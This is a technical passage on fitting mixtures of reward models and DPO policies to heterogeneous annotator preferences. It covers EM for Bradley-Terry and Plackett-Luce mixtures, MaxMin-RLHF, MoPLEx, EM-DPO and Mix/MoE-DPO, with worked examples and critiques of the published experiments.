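$$\frac{4(0.859) + 1(0.063) + 3(0.575)}{5(0.859 + 0.063 + 0.575)} = \frac{5.224}{7.486} = 0.698$$

This gives $w_1 = \log(0.698/0.302) = 0.84$. For type 2 the share is 2.776/7.514 = 0.369, and $w_2 = -0.53$.

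The total log-likelihood rises from −10.312 to −10.284, which makes the data about 3% more probable. B's log-likelihood rises from −3.498 to −3.437 and C's from −3.707 to −3.668, but A's falls from −3.107 to −3.179 because type 1's preference for length has weakened.

EM converges slowly from here. The second round moves the weights to 0.79 and −0.54, and they end up near 0.6 and −1.0, with a little over two-thirds of the population in type 1 and a log-likelihood of about −10.24. A single reward model for all three annotators reaches −10.36. The mixture's improvement of about 0.12 is tiny for two extra parameters, so these 15 choices are no evidence that two types exist, even though EM returned two with opposite tastes.

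### Separate models or heads on a shared body

With K separate reward models, step 6 splits into K independent training runs, and each network can learn whatever features its type cares about. The alternative is one network body that turns a prompt and response into a feature vector $\phi(x,y)$, with a small reward head for each type:

$$r_k(x,y) = w_k^\top \phi(x,y)$$

One pass through the body serves all K types, which saves a lot of computing.

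If the body stays frozen, refitting a head is the logistic regression from the first section with responsibilities as weights. Standard solvers find its optimum, so every round is an exact EM round. If the body trains too, the K losses share parameters and have to be minimized together. They should be added without dividing each by its type's total responsibility, because dividing would let a 5% type influence the body as much as a 95% type. Some developers may want that, but it is a different objective, and the guarantee on the likelihood doesn't apply to it.

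A shared body helps rare types most, since a few dozen annotators can't supply enough data to train billions of parameters but may supply enough to train a head. The drawback is that types can differ only in how they weigh the same features. In the first section's example, a single model trained on the pooled choices scored short and detailed answers almost equally, so its training did little to make it represent detail well. A body taken from such a model may be weakest on the features that distinguish the types.

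In *MoPLEx*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) train K adapters, small sets of extra parameters that modify a base language model, so each type can change the features slightly without having its own network. With fewer than a few hundred annotators, it seems safer to start with heads on a frozen body, then move to adapters if the heads can't fit what the types disagree about.

### Ranked ballots and the Plackett-Luce mixture

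Statisticians worked out this loop for rankings well before anyone applied it to language models. Irish voters rank the candidates in an election, and Gormley and Murphy (2007), in *Exploring Voting Blocs within the Irish Electorate*, looked for blocs of like-minded voters in such rankings. They described each bloc with the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The voter picks a favorite from the whole list, then a favorite from the remaining candidates, and so on. If $r_{(t)}$ is the reward of the item in place $t$, a ranking of $m$ items has probability

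$$\prod_{t=1}^{m-1} \frac{e^{r_{(t)}}}{\sum_{l=t}^{m} e^{r_{(l)}}}$$

With two items, this is the Bradley-Terry model. A full ranking of five candidates contains four linked choices by one person, so it provides some of the repeated evidence that a single two-way comparison lacks.

Their E-step replaces each voter's unknown bloc membership with its expected value, which is the responsibility. The M-step has no closed form, so they solved it with a minorize-maximize (MM) algorithm. This repeatedly maximizes a simpler function that lies below the true one and touches it at the current estimate, much as EM itself does with its lower bound. In an exit poll of 2,498 voters from the 1997 presidential election, the fit found four blocs:

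- 23% of voters, who gave Mary Banotti their first preference with probability 0.81
- 27%, who gave it to Mary McAleese with probability 0.83
- 36%, who leaned toward McAleese (0.58) over Banotti (0.25)
- 14%, whose favorite was Rosemary Scallon (0.47)

No one knows the voters' true blocs, so the evidence for them is that they match what political scientists already believed about the campaign.

Gormley and Murphy also included a bloc that ranks at random, for voters who fit no pattern. In a poll four weeks before the vote, 40% of respondents fell into this bloc. A reward mixture can do the same with no extra training by adding a type whose rewards are all zero, so that it gives every choice a probability of ½. Without this type, careless annotators have to be assigned to one of the real types, which makes its estimated rewards less accurate.

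The MM step is slow when there are many items. *Efficient and Accurate Learning of Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Nguyen and Zhang, 2023) replaces it with EM-LSR, named after Luce spectral ranking. EM-LSR builds a random walk that moves more often to items that have beaten the current one in many choices, with each choice weighted by its responsibility. The walk spends the most time on the strongest items, and the logarithm of the time spent on an item gives its reward. The method rebuilds the walk from the new rewards until they converge. Nguyen and Zhang prove that the final rewards exactly maximize the weighted likelihood.

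On rankings of 25 films, EM-LSR took 3,710 seconds and the MM version took 63,000. Their log-likelihoods on test data were nearly the same (−49.191 and −49.186). Nguyen and Zhang also choose starting values by spectral clustering, because EM is only guaranteed to reach a stationary point, where the likelihood is locally flat, and that point may be far from the best solution.

EM-LSR can't train a reward network, because it fits a separate reward for each item and needs many choices about the same items, and a language model's responses are nearly all different. But Nguyen and Zhang's paper still gives a reason to keep the responsibilities as weights. An earlier algorithm assigned each ranking to one type at random, with probabilities equal to the responsibilities, and then refitted each type without weights. They found that this gave worse estimates and saved little time.

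They also compared EM-LSR with a method that breaks every ranking into all the pairs it implies and maximizes their weighted Bradley-Terry likelihood. With 100 films, the pairs method did worse on test data (−329.6 against −325.9) and took more than twice as long. Preference datasets often store a ranking of several responses as pairs, so fitting an ordinary Bradley-Terry mixture to them replaces the true likelihood in the same way.

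Treating the pairs from a ranking as independent evidence harms the E-step more than the M-step. Suppose the two types from the previous section, with rewards 1, 0, −1 and −1, 0, 1 for responses A, B and C, are the candidates for an annotator who ranks the responses A, B, C. Under the Plackett-Luce model, this ranking is 20 times as probable for type 1 as for type 2. Multiplying the probabilities of the pairs A over B, B over C and A over C gives a ratio of 55, because the third pair partly repeats the first two. The overcounting grows with longer rankings, and the responsibilities become far too close to 0 or 1.

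### From items to reward functions

Ballots and film rankings concern a fixed list of items. In *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) fitted a mixture of rewards that are weighted sums of features, which can score items no one has ranked. They used rankings of six robot movements at a time, such as an arm placing a banana on one of three shelves. A theorem they take from earlier work guarantees that rankings of six items are enough to identify two types for nearly all parameter values.

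They draw many samples of the weights and mixture shares from the posterior distribution, which describes how probable different values are given the rankings. They need the whole distribution to choose as the next question the one whose answer should tell them most about the types. They did not use EM because it returns only a single best estimate.

In simulations of 100 pairs of experts with randomly drawn preferences, each pair answering 15 questions, the error of a two-type model fell with more answers, while the error of a one-type model didn't. In a study with 24 people, each question about a simulated spacecraft came with one of two instructions, to land softly on the pad or to stay in the air as long as possible, and the instruction was hidden from the algorithm. With actively chosen questions, the model needed 9 or 10 answers to match the accuracy it reached with 15 random ones,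 about 35% fewer. This supports the previous section's advice to include questions that divide people.

### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty and colleagues brought these ideas to language-model rewards in MaxMin-RLHF. Their reward-learning procedure, Algorithm 2, takes as input the preference data, the number of user groups, a loss function, a stopping criterion and a pretrained reward model for each group. It then repeats two steps until the criterion is met:

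- **E-step:** assign each person $h$ to the group $u$ whose reward model gives the highest product of Bradley-Terry probabilities over all of that person's comparisons.
- **M-step:** update each group's reward model by minimizing the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on the data of the people assigned to it.

The algorithm has no mixture weights or fractional responsibilities, so it is a hard-assignment variant of the loop above. In the three-annotator example, it would put A and C in the first type and B in the second, and the refitted weights would be 0.85 and −1.39 instead of 0.84 and −0.53. Leaving out the mixture weights treats all types as equally common, which matters for people with few comparisons when one type is much larger. An implementation should sum logarithms where the algorithm multiplies probabilities.

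The result depends heavily on the pretrained reward models, but the algorithm doesn't specify how to obtain them. Copies of one model won't work, because every group would then give a person the same score. Training each model on labeled data from its group would require the group labels that the algorithm is supposed to infer. A developer with unlabeled data has to produce K different models some other way.

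The main test of the clustering used reward models built on Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model. GPT-4 simulated two groups of annotators by following opposed instructions. In the first pair, one group preferred answers that an elementary school student could understand, and the other preferred answers that only a PhD student in the field could follow. The other two pairs contrasted concise answers with very informative ones, and friendly, funny answers with unfriendly ones. Each experiment mixed two groups of 40 simulated users, with 30 from each group used for training and 10 for testing. With K set to 2, the algorithm had assigned every user to the right group after the fourth iteration, and the results were similar on all three pairs.

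This shows that the loop runs on reward models of a realistic size and can recover groups that really exist. But perfect recovery is fairly easy in this setting. If the two reward models predict a given choice with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, simple counting over about 50 comparisons per user would sort all 60 users correctly about nine times in ten. Everyone in a group followed the same instruction, so users did not differ within a group or fall between groups. The number of groups was also known in advance.

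The groups were also equal in size, although the paper's case for mixtures depends on unequal ones. Chakraborty and colleagues trained a single reward model on the first pair of groups. With equal numbers of users, its accuracy was 67% on one group and 70% on the other. With ten users from one group for each user from the other, its accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing. The clustering experiment does not cover this 10:1 ratio, where the small group has the least data to train its own model and a mixture would be most useful.

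MaxMin-RLHF then trains a policy to raise the lowest average reward among the groups. However, the Bradley-Terry loss leaves each type's rewards free to shift by a constant, and a shift can change which group has the lowest average. Nguyen and Zhang avoid this ambiguity by centering each type's rewards at zero. A reward model's outputs could be centered in the same way over a fixed set of responses to each prompt.

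### Reward mixtures from 2025 and 2026

*The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses an adaptation of Algorithm 2 as a baseline for estimating a population's average reward, with rewards that are linear in $d$ features. It fits one model to all users and, in place of the pretrained models, draws the K starting weight vectors from a normal distribution centered on that model's weights, with variance $1/d$ for each weight. The loop stops when no user changes cluster. The baseline then estimates the average reward as the mean of the users' cluster weights, counting each user once. Anonymous comparisons don't determine this average in general, as the previous section explained, but here each comparison is labeled with its user.

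Li and colleagues fit a mixture of Plackett-Luce models with the soft updates described above. They define the score of a response as the implied reward from DPO, so each adapter is also a policy. They assign a type to each ranking rather than to each annotator, which suits UltraFeedback, one of their datasets, because its rankings reflect different criteria such as helpfulness and truthfulness.

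They start from a limit on what short rankings can reveal. Suppose half the population ranks four responses A, B, C, D and the other half ranks them B, A, D, C. If each ranking covers only three of the responses, the data look the same as if the halves had ranked them A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. No ranking of three responses includes both the choice between A and B and the choice between C and D, so the data can't show whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D. In general, a mixture of $k$ Plackett-Luce models over $m$ items isn't identifiable when $m \le 2k-1$.

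That result assumes a free reward for every item and no link between rankings. Annotator IDs link rankings made by the same person. If one person compares A with B and C with D, the two answers together distinguish the two populations.

Li and colleagues tested the limit on artificial data in which each response was a list of $k$ integers and type $c$'s preferences depended only on the $c$-th integer. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on rankings of 2 to 8 responses. With two responses per ranking and three or four types, the model sorted held-out rankings into types no better than chance. Someone who knew the true rewards couldn't always identify the type from a single comparison, but would still do much better than chance. If the integers are independent and the rankings follow them exactly, the best possible accuracy with three types is about 58%, against 33% for guessing. The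 chance-level results therefore show that the fit failed. With longer rankings, the model recovered the types.

Human annotators seldom rank eight responses, so MoPLEx lengthens the rankings by having the base model generate extra responses. It places these below the ones people ranked, without ranking them against each other. This changes only the denominators of the Plackett-Luce formula, which now include the extra responses. To limit the computation, MoPLEx scores only a few responses exactly and estimates the other scores from the gradient of the score with respect to the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the text inside the model. The average squared relative error of these estimates stayed below 5% on models of up to 34 billion parameters.

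On UltraFeedback and on PERSONA, a dataset with several annotator subpopulations, MoPLEx improved clustering accuracy by an average of 43.7% and ranking accuracy by 15.2% over a single Plackett-Luce model and a mixture of Bradley-Terry models. The clustering figure somewhat overstates the method's advantage, since a single model can't sort rankings into types. The gain over exact training on the original short rankings is a better measure of the benefit of adding responses. It was 4.6% when the rankings became three times as long.

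Li and colleagues prove that the lengthened rankings make the mixture identifiable if there are at least $k$ extra responses with distinct scores. The proof assumes that any response, including a generated one, could have ranked near the top, whereas the method always places generated responses at the bottom. When Li and colleagues checked this placement with a trained ranking model, over 81% of the generated responses scored below the existing ones. But no annotator judged the generated responses, so they provide no information about how the types differ. The modest gain may come more from better-trained scores than from newly identifiable types. Where developers can still collect data, more comparisons per annotator are a more reliable fix.

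## Fitting K policies with EM-DPO

A mixture of reward models only scores responses, so developers would still have to run reinforcement learning K times to get a language model for each type. EM-DPO fits the K policies directly with EM, without reward models. Chidambaram and colleagues posted it in May 2024 with a small simulation. Their October 2025 revision, which led to the AISTATS 2026 paper, added ternary comparisons and experiments on a language model.

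### Policies in place of rewards

EM-DPO gives each type its own policy $\pi_k$ and uses the implied reward from DPO wherever the mixture likelihood needs $r_k$:

$$\hat r_k(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_k(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

All types share the same reference policy and $\beta$. The probability that type $k$ makes a recorded two-way choice is then $p_{ijk} = \sigma\big(\hat r_k(x,y_w) - \hat r_k(x,y_l)\big)$, as in DPO.

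Rafailov and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that an implied reward can match any reward function up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. This constant does not affect choices between responses to the same prompt, so K policies can in principle express every mixture that K reward models can, provided the networks are flexible enough.

For a ternary comparison, the annotator sees a set $C$ of three responses and picks $y_w$. The three-way choice formula gives

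$$p_{ijk} = \frac{e^{\hat r_k(x,y_w)}}{\sum_{y \in C} e^{\hat r_k(x,y)}}$$

The term $\beta \log Z_k(x)$, which DPO can't compute, drops out here too, because adding it to all three rewards multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by the same factor. *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (2024) derived a training loss called S-DPO from the same choice formula for recommender systems, where a user picks one item and passes over several others. EM-DPO uses a weighted version of this loss.

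### Where the prompts cancel

The full record of an annotator includes the prompts as well as the choices. If the chance of seeing prompt $x$ depends on the type, the probability of annotator $i$'s record under type $k$ is $\prod_j p_{ijk}\, P(x_{ij} \mid k)$, and Bayes' rule gives

$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\eta_k \prod_j p_{ijk}\, P(x_{ij} \mid k)}{\sum_\ell \eta_\ell \prod_j p_{ij\ell}\, P(x_{ij} \mid \ell)}$$

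Chidambaram and colleagues assume that $P(x \mid k)$ is the same function $\rho(x)$ for every type. The product $\prod_j \rho(x_{ij})$ then factors out of the sum in the denominator and cancels with the same product in the numerator. This leaves the E-step from the first section, with the probabilities $p_{ijk}$ computed from the policies.

In the M-step, taking the logarithm puts $\rho$ in a separate term, $\sum_i \sum_j \log \rho(x_{ij})$, that contains neither the policies nor the mixture weights. This term doesn't affect which policies and weights maximize the objective, so EM-DPO doesn't need to model the distribution of prompts.

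The 2024 version notes that developers may send annotators prompts that suit their skills, which would violate the assumption. Suppose 60% of type 1's prompts and 20% of type 2's prompts concern code. Each code prompt should then triple the odds that an annotator is type 1, and five should multiply the odds by 243, before considering any choices. EM-DPO ignores this evidence, so it underestimates type 1's responsibility for the programmers and trains type 2's policy on some of their choices.

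Developers who know each prompt's topic can correct this within EM. They keep the factor $P(x \mid k)$ in the E-step and estimate it as the share of type $k$'s prompts that are on the same topic as $x$. In the M-step, they update these shares by weighting each annotator's prompts by that annotator's responsibility for type $k$.

### One round of EM-DPO

A round follows the loop from the previous section, with two changes.

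1. In the E-step, $\log p_{ijk}$ comes from the log-probability of every response under each of the K policies, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The reference policy never changes, so its log-probabilities can go into storage once.
2. The M-step trains each policy with DPO (or S-DPO for ternary data), multiplying the loss on each comparison by the annotator's responsibility for that type.

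After the last round, EM-DPO returns the K policies and the responsibilities. Chidambaram and colleagues then merge the policies into one using a min-max regret rule.

The gradient makes the update concrete. For one ternary comparison by annotator $i$, the M-step moves policy $k$ in the direction

$$\beta\,\gamma_{ik} \sum_{l} q_l \big[\nabla \log \pi_k(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_k(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

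where the sum covers the two rejected responses and $q_l$ is the probability that policy $k$ currently gives to $y_l$ winning. The update raises the chosen response and lowers both rejected ones, and it lowers most the one that the policy wrongly expected to win.

Multiplying all of a type's responsibilities by the same number doesn't change which policy is best, and it hardly changes the training steps, because the experiments use RMSprop, an optimizer that divides each gradient by a running average of its size. So a type's policy specializes only if its responsibilities differ between annotators. If every annotator has a responsibility of about 0.25 for type $k$, that type's policy becomes an ordinary DPO model of the whole population.

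The published algorithm starts in this condition because its input is K copies of the reference policy. Chidambaram and colleagues avoid this by taking the first assignments from K-means, a standard clustering method.

### The missing β

The revised paper's appendix derives the choice probability above, with $\beta$ in the exponent, but Algorithm 1 in the main text omits $\beta$. The algorithm in the 2024 version includes it, so the omission is probably a mistake made while adding ternary comparisons.

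It matters because the language-model experiments set $\beta$ to 0.1. Suppose an annotator chooses A from three responses, and the models assign them these log-probabilities:

| Response | Reference policy | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Log-ratio, policy 1 | Log-ratio, policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −40 | −38 | −41 | 2 | −1 |
| B | −42 | −43 | −41 | −1 | 1 |
| C | −45 | −46 | −44 | −1 | 1 |

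Without $\beta$, policy 1 gives the choice a probability of $e^2/(e^2 + 2e^{-1}) = 0.909$ and policy 2 gives it 0.063. If the two types are equally common, type 1's responsibility is 0.935. With $\beta = 0.1$, the log-ratios shrink to 0.2 and −0.1 for policy 1 and to −0.1 and 0.1 for policy 2. The probabilities become 0.403 and 0.290, and the responsibility falls to 0.581. Raising the responsibility to 95% would take two such choices by the same annotator under the first formula and nine under the second.

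Leaving $\beta$ out of both steps is harmless because it is the same as setting $\beta = 1$. But someone who codes the E-step from Algorithm 1 and then passes $\beta = 0.1$ to a standard DPO trainer uses different likelihoods in the two steps. Each policy's preferences are then ten times stronger in the E-step than in the M-step. As a result, annotators are assigned almost entirely to one policy too early, and EM no longer guarantees that the log-likelihood never falls.

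Using $\beta = 0.1$ consistently is correct, but it makes the fit slow to start. If type 1 chooses A over B 80% of the time, its reward gap is log 4. With $\beta = 1$, the policy must raise the probability of A relative to B to four times its value under the reference policy. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is $4^{10}$, or about a million. A policy that reached this ratio would produce the same choice probabilities and responsibilities as a fully fitted policy with $\beta = 1$. But policies start at the reference and take small steps, so for many rounds their implied reward gaps are too small and the responsibilities are too flat.

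Flat responsibilities also limit how much the policies separate in the next M-step. Suppose there are two equally large groups, one that chooses A 80% of the time and one that chooses it 20% of the time, and the responsibilities for the right type average 0.6. Policy 1 then trains on data in which A wins 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of the time, and policy 2 on data in which A wins 44% of the time. Each round can widen the difference, but the five rounds in the paper's experiments may be too few.

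Developers could avoid the problem by finding the types before training the policies. Reward models have no $\beta$, so developers could fit a mixture of small reward heads until the responsibilities converge, then run weighted DPO once per type with whatever $\beta$ produces good text.

### The first test, with three possible responses

The 2024 version tests EM-DPO on a problem without language. Each prompt is three random numbers between 0 and 1, and there are three possible responses. Each of three groups of annotators has a different favorite response. Its reward for that response is ten times the sum of the three numbers, and its reward for each of the other two is about zero. The simulation draws 200 annotators from the groups, which have shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, and each annotator makes ten comparisons. The policy is a three-layer network with ten units per layer, and $\beta$ is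 1.

In the random draw, the groups made up 53.5%, 33.5% and 13% of the annotators, and EM-DPO's mixture weights converged to those figures. A single DPO policy chose only the largest group's favorite.

The types are easy to tell apart here. The reward gap averages 15, so annotators practically always pick their favorite when it appears in a pair. If each pair consists of two independent random draws, the favorite appears against another response in four out of nine pairs, and only about 0.3% of annotators would never see such a pair among their ten. The simulation confirms that the algorithm works when the data identify almost every annotator's type. It doesn't test weak preferences or a policy that can only partly fit the annotators' preferences.

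### How the experiments score a mixture

The revised paper fits EM-DPO to Mistral 7B v0.3, an open language model with about 7 billion parameters, using five rounds of EM, a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ and $\beta = 0.1$. It compares the result with three baselines:

- Vanilla DPO, a single DPO model trained on everyone's comparisons.
- Cluster DPO, which averages the embeddings (numerical summaries) of the texts each user preferred, splits users into two clusters with K-means and trains a DPO model on each cluster.
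- True Label DPO, which trains one DPO model per group on a large amount of data with the real group labels. It indicates what a method could achieve if it knew the types.

There are two scores. Accuracy is the share of held-out choices for which the policy gives the chosen response the higher implied reward. The reward margin of a group $g$ is the average difference in implied reward between the chosen and rejected responses, taken from whichever policy does best on that group:

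$$\text{margin}(g) = \max_k \; \mathbb{E}_{g}\big[\hat r_k(x,y_w) - \hat r_k(x,y_l)\big]$$

The margin has a serious weakness: it rewards overconfidence without limit, because each policy is graded by its own implied reward. Suppose a group chooses A over B 73.1% of the time, which means a true reward gap of 1. A policy that implies exactly this gap has a margin of 0.731 − 0.269 = 0.46. A policy that implies a gap of 3 has the same accuracy and three times the margin, 1.39. But it gives the choices an average log-probability of −0.86, which is worse than the correct policy's −0.58 and even a coin flip's −0.69.

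Unlike accuracy, the margin measures how strongly a policy distinguishes between responses. A policy that ranks responses correctly but barely distinguishes them will write nearly the same text as the reference policy. A low margin can indicate this problem, but a high margin can come from a good fit, longer training or overconfidence. EM-DPO trains for one epoch in each of five rounds, so its policies may go through the data five times. The paper gives no matching schedule for the baselines.

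A second problem is that taking the maximum over policies favors methods with more policies. EM-DPO chooses among four policies for each group, Cluster DPO among two, and Vanilla DPO has only one. If four equally good policies differ only by independent random errors, the best of the four will score on average about one standard error above their true level, because the same data are used to choose the policy and evaluate it. The choice also requires knowing each user's group. A deployed system would have to infer the group from the user's own comparisons, and neither language-model experiment reports how often EM-DPO's responsibilities assigned users to the right group.

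### Opinions from four countries

GlobalOpinionQA is a collection of national poll results on politics, religion, economics and related topics. Chidambaram and colleagues use it to simulate users from Britain (15%), Indonesia (20%), Mexico (30%) and Pakistan (35%), with each country as one type. Each user answers 32 different questions by drawing from their country's distribution of answers. For example, a Mexican user asked about using the army against drug traffickers has an 84% chance of supporting it, a 13% chance of opposing it and a 3% chance of declining to answer. The drawn answer is the preferred option, and the simulation picks another at random as the rejected one. The 1,500 training users produce 48,000 comparisons, all two-way, and another 400 users are for testing.

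This procedure is consistent with the Bradley-Terry model if every other option is equally likely to be the rejected one. A Mexican user then chooses support over oppose in 84/(84 + 13) = 87% of the comparisons between them, as predicted by a reward equal to the logarithm of the poll share. But how often each pair comes up depends on the country. On this question, the pair "oppose" and "decline" comes up for 8% of Mexican users, and would come up for about 32% of users in a country where 60% oppose and 3% decline. The likelihood omits this evidence about a user's country for the same reason that it omits evidence from prompts that depend on type.

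The table gives accuracy, with the reward margin in parentheses. The last column weights each country's accuracy by its share of the users.

| Method | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True Label DPO | 0.703 (0.733) | 0.740 (1.302) | 0.738 (1.233) | 0.779 (1.183) | 0.748 |
| EM-DPO | 0.710 (0.853) | 0.715 (1.474) | 0.747 (1.558) | 0.767 (1.617) | 0.742 |
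| Cluster DPO | 0.702 (0.750) | 0.718 (1.228) | 0.747 (1.307) | 0.765 (1.163) | 0.741 |
| Vanilla DPO | 0.681 (0.613) | 0.732 (1.139) | 0.754 (1.187) | 0.754 (1.187) | 0.739 |

EM-DPO has the highest margin in every country, above even the models trained with the true labels. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that it may have found structure within the labeled groups, but the accuracies don't support this. If it had found real subgroups, it should predict choices better, and overall it predicts them slightly worse. In Pakistan, its margin is 37% higher than True Label DPO's, while its accuracy is 1.2 points lower. More confident policies would also produce higher margins without better accuracy.

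Vanilla DPO is more accurate than EM-DPO in Indonesia (0.732 against 0.715) and Mexico (0.754 against 0.747). EM-DPO is more accurate in Pakistan by 1.3 points and in Britain by 2.9 points. The British result is the table's best evidence for EM-DPO, because Britain is the smallest group, which a single model should fit worst, and True Label DPO also improves on Vanilla DPO there.

These differences are small relative to the likely noise. The paper reports no error bars, but its settings list 256 evaluation examples, and an accuracy of 0.74 measured on that many has a standard error of 2.7 points. Even if the evaluation used all 12,800 comparisons from the test users, the standard error for Britain would be about one point.

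More importantly, no mixture can gain much on this dataset. Knowing every user's country raises weighted accuracy by less than one point over a single model, from 0.739 to 0.748. Cluster DPO, with half as many policies, comes within 0.1 points of EM-DPO. The four countries probably favor the same answer to most of these questions. The test also reuses the training questions, because the simulation holds back only three of the eleven rewordings of each one. The scores therefore measure how well the policies learned the countries' answers to a fixed list of questions, but don't show whether the types carry over to new topics.

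### Opposite personalities with one choice each

The second experiment is much harder and says more about the method. MPI is a set of 990 short phrases about personality, such as "act wild and crazy". Each has a score of −1, 0 or 1 on one of five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Chidambaram and colleagues define three personalities as weights on these traits in that order:

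- P1 = (3, 0, 2, 0, −2.5), 30% of users
- P2 = (−3, 0, −2, 0, 2.5), 30% of users
- P3 = (0, 2, 0, 2, 0), 40% of users

A phrase's reward is the personality's weight on the phrase's trait times the phrase's score on that trait, so P1 gives a phrase that scores 1 on openness a reward of 3. Each simulated user is asked to choose the option that resonates most with their personality and chooses once, from either two or three phrases. P2 is the exact opposite of P1, so their two-way choices cancel in the pooled data, and one such choice per user isn't enough to detect either group.

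| Method | P1 | P2 | P3 | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True Label DPO | 0.760 (0.977) | 0.773 (1.226) | 0.710 (0.696) | 0.744 |
| EM-DPO, ternary | 0.584 (0.152) | 0.584 (0.423) | 0.634 (0.729) | 0.604 |
| EM-DPO, binary | 0.515 (0.116) | 0.550 (0.134) | 0.651 (0.585) | 0.580 |
| Cluster DPO, ternary | 0.560 (0.246) | 0.562 (0.257) | 0.591 (0.688) | 0.573 |
| Cluster DPO, binary | 0.544 (0.222) | 0.547 (0.223) | 0.584 (0.546) | 0.561 |
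| Vanilla DPO | 0.532 (0.031) | 0.512 (0.020) | 0.666 (0.228) | 0.580 |

Users choose with some randomness, so no policy can reach 100%. If the phrases were spread evenly over the traits, with equal numbers scoring 1 and −1, a policy that matched the personality exactly would predict about 81% of P1's two-way choices and 72% of P3's. The true-label models are therefore close to the ceiling on P3 and somewhat below it on the other two.

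Second, when the preferences of P1 and P2 cancel, the phrase that P3 prefers wins slightly more often in the pooled data. In theory, a perfect single model would therefore rank phrases as P3 does. It would be as accurate on P3 as a model made for P3, and no better than chance on P1 and P2. Vanilla DPO's results closely match this prediction, with accuracies of 0.666 on P3, 0.532 on P1 and 0.512 on P2.

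Chidambaram and colleagues conclude that EM-DPO with ternary data performs best on both margins and accuracy. It is the most accurate method on P1 and P2, where it scores 0.584, but on P3 it scores 0.634, below Vanilla DPO (0.666) and binary EM-DPO (0.651). Its margin on P1 is 0.152, also below the 0.246 of ternary Cluster DPO. They also say that ternary Cluster DPO surpasses binary EM-DPO. Cluster DPO does have the larger margin on all three, but its accuracy on P3 is six points lower.

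Cluster DPO's margins may partly come from how it forms its clusters. When each user has made one choice, it groups users who picked similar phrases. A DPO model trained on a cluster then learns to favor such phrases, whether or not those users share a personality.

The ternary theory predicts the gain on the opposite pair, P1 and P2, but sampling noise could account for some of it. P2 disfavors each phrase as much as P1 favors it, so on two-way choices any single policy's expected accuracies on P1 and P2 add up to exactly 1. Vanilla DPO's add up to 1.044. Assuming 256 evaluation examples per personality, the standard error of that sum is 0.044, so an excess of this size is ordinary. Under the same assumption, ternary EM-DPO's average lead of 6.2 points over Vanilla DPO on P1 and P2 is about two standard errors, before allowing for the choice of the best of four policies. Its lead of 2.3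 points over ternary Cluster DPO is less than one standard error.

The comparison between binary and ternary data is also suggestive, but it mixes the effect of identifiability with the effect of extra information, since a choice from three phrases shows that one phrase beat two others. Cluster DPO, which doesn't depend on the identifiability theorem, gains between 0.7 and 1.6 points from ternary data. EM-DPO gains 6.9 points on P1 and 3.4 on P2, and loses 1.7 on P3. P1 and P2 are the two groups that cancel in binary data, so their larger gains fit the theory. So does binary EM-DPO's overall score of 0.580, which is the same as a single model's.

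Even with ternary data, EM-DPO closes only about a quarter of the gap between Vanilla DPO and True Label DPO on P1 and P2, probably because the evidence in the E-step is weak. The average margin of 0.152 for P1 corresponds to predicting a typical two-way choice with a probability of about 54%. When a user makes just one choice, responsibilities based on such predictions stay close to the mixture weights.

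The small $\beta$ probably contributes. Under the same assumption of evenly spread phrases, a policy that matched P1's rewards exactly would have a margin of about 1.9. True Label DPO reaches only 0.98 on P1 and 1.23 on P2, even though it needs no E-step, so its policies seem to have stopped well short of the true rewards. Ternary EM-DPO has even smaller margins on these groups, 0.152 and 0.423, and its E-step uses implied rewards of that size.

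Chidambaram and colleagues also used the margin to choose the number of types. They fitted four policies on both datasets, including MPI, which has only three personalities, because the margin peaked at four or grew little beyond it. Accuracy showed no trend as the number of policies changed.

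## Assigning types to single comparisons: Mix-DPO and MoE-DPO

EM-DPO requires a dataset that shows which comparisons came from the same person. *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (Bohne, Polak and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement by giving every comparison its own hidden type, so the fit never uses annotator IDs. The same annotator can belong to one type in one comparison and to another in the next.

### The likelihood

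Under their model, response $y_w$ beats $y_l$ with probability

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \eta_k(x)\,\sigma\big(r_k(x,y_w) - r_k(x,y_l)\big)$$

This is the comparison-level likelihood from the section on data, except that the mixture weights can depend on the prompt. Mix-DPO uses the same weights for every prompt. MoE-DPO predicts them from the prompt with a small gating network, which can also take data about the user as input. MoE stands for mixture of experts, and "experts" is the paper's name for types.

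The gate helps because a single choice provides little evidence about its type. If the gate gives type 1 a weight of 0.9 on prompts about code, most of the evidence comes from the prompt. EM-DPO instead assumes that prompts carry no information about type.

For both versions, if the data is anonymous and every prompt comes with only one pair of responses, a flexible enough single model can match any mixture exactly, so the mixture cannot achieve a higher likelihood.

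### The minibatch loop

Each round of training has five steps, where $p_{jk}$ is the probability that type $k$ gives to the recorded choice in comparison $j$.

1. Draw a small batch of comparisons (64 in the experiments).
2. Compute the responsibilities, $\gamma_{jk} = \eta_k(x_j)\,p_{jk} \big/ \sum_l \eta_l(x_j)\,p_{jl}$.
3. Update each policy on its DPO loss, weighting comparison $j$ by $\gamma_{jk}$.
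4. Recompute each type's rewards from its new policy.
5. Recompute the responsibilities and update the mixture weights.

In step 5, Mix-DPO sets each weight to the average responsibility in the batch, which is a noisy estimate. With three equally common types, and each comparison clearly belonging to one of them, a type's weight would vary by about 6 percentage points (one standard error) from batch to batch. A running average over many batches would be steadier.

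MoE-DPO trains the gate as a classifier, with the responsibilities as its labels, by minimizing $-\sum_j \sum_k \gamma_{jk} \log \eta_k(x_j)$. Developers who already have K specialized models can freeze them and train only the gate.

### Whether direct gradient training is unstable

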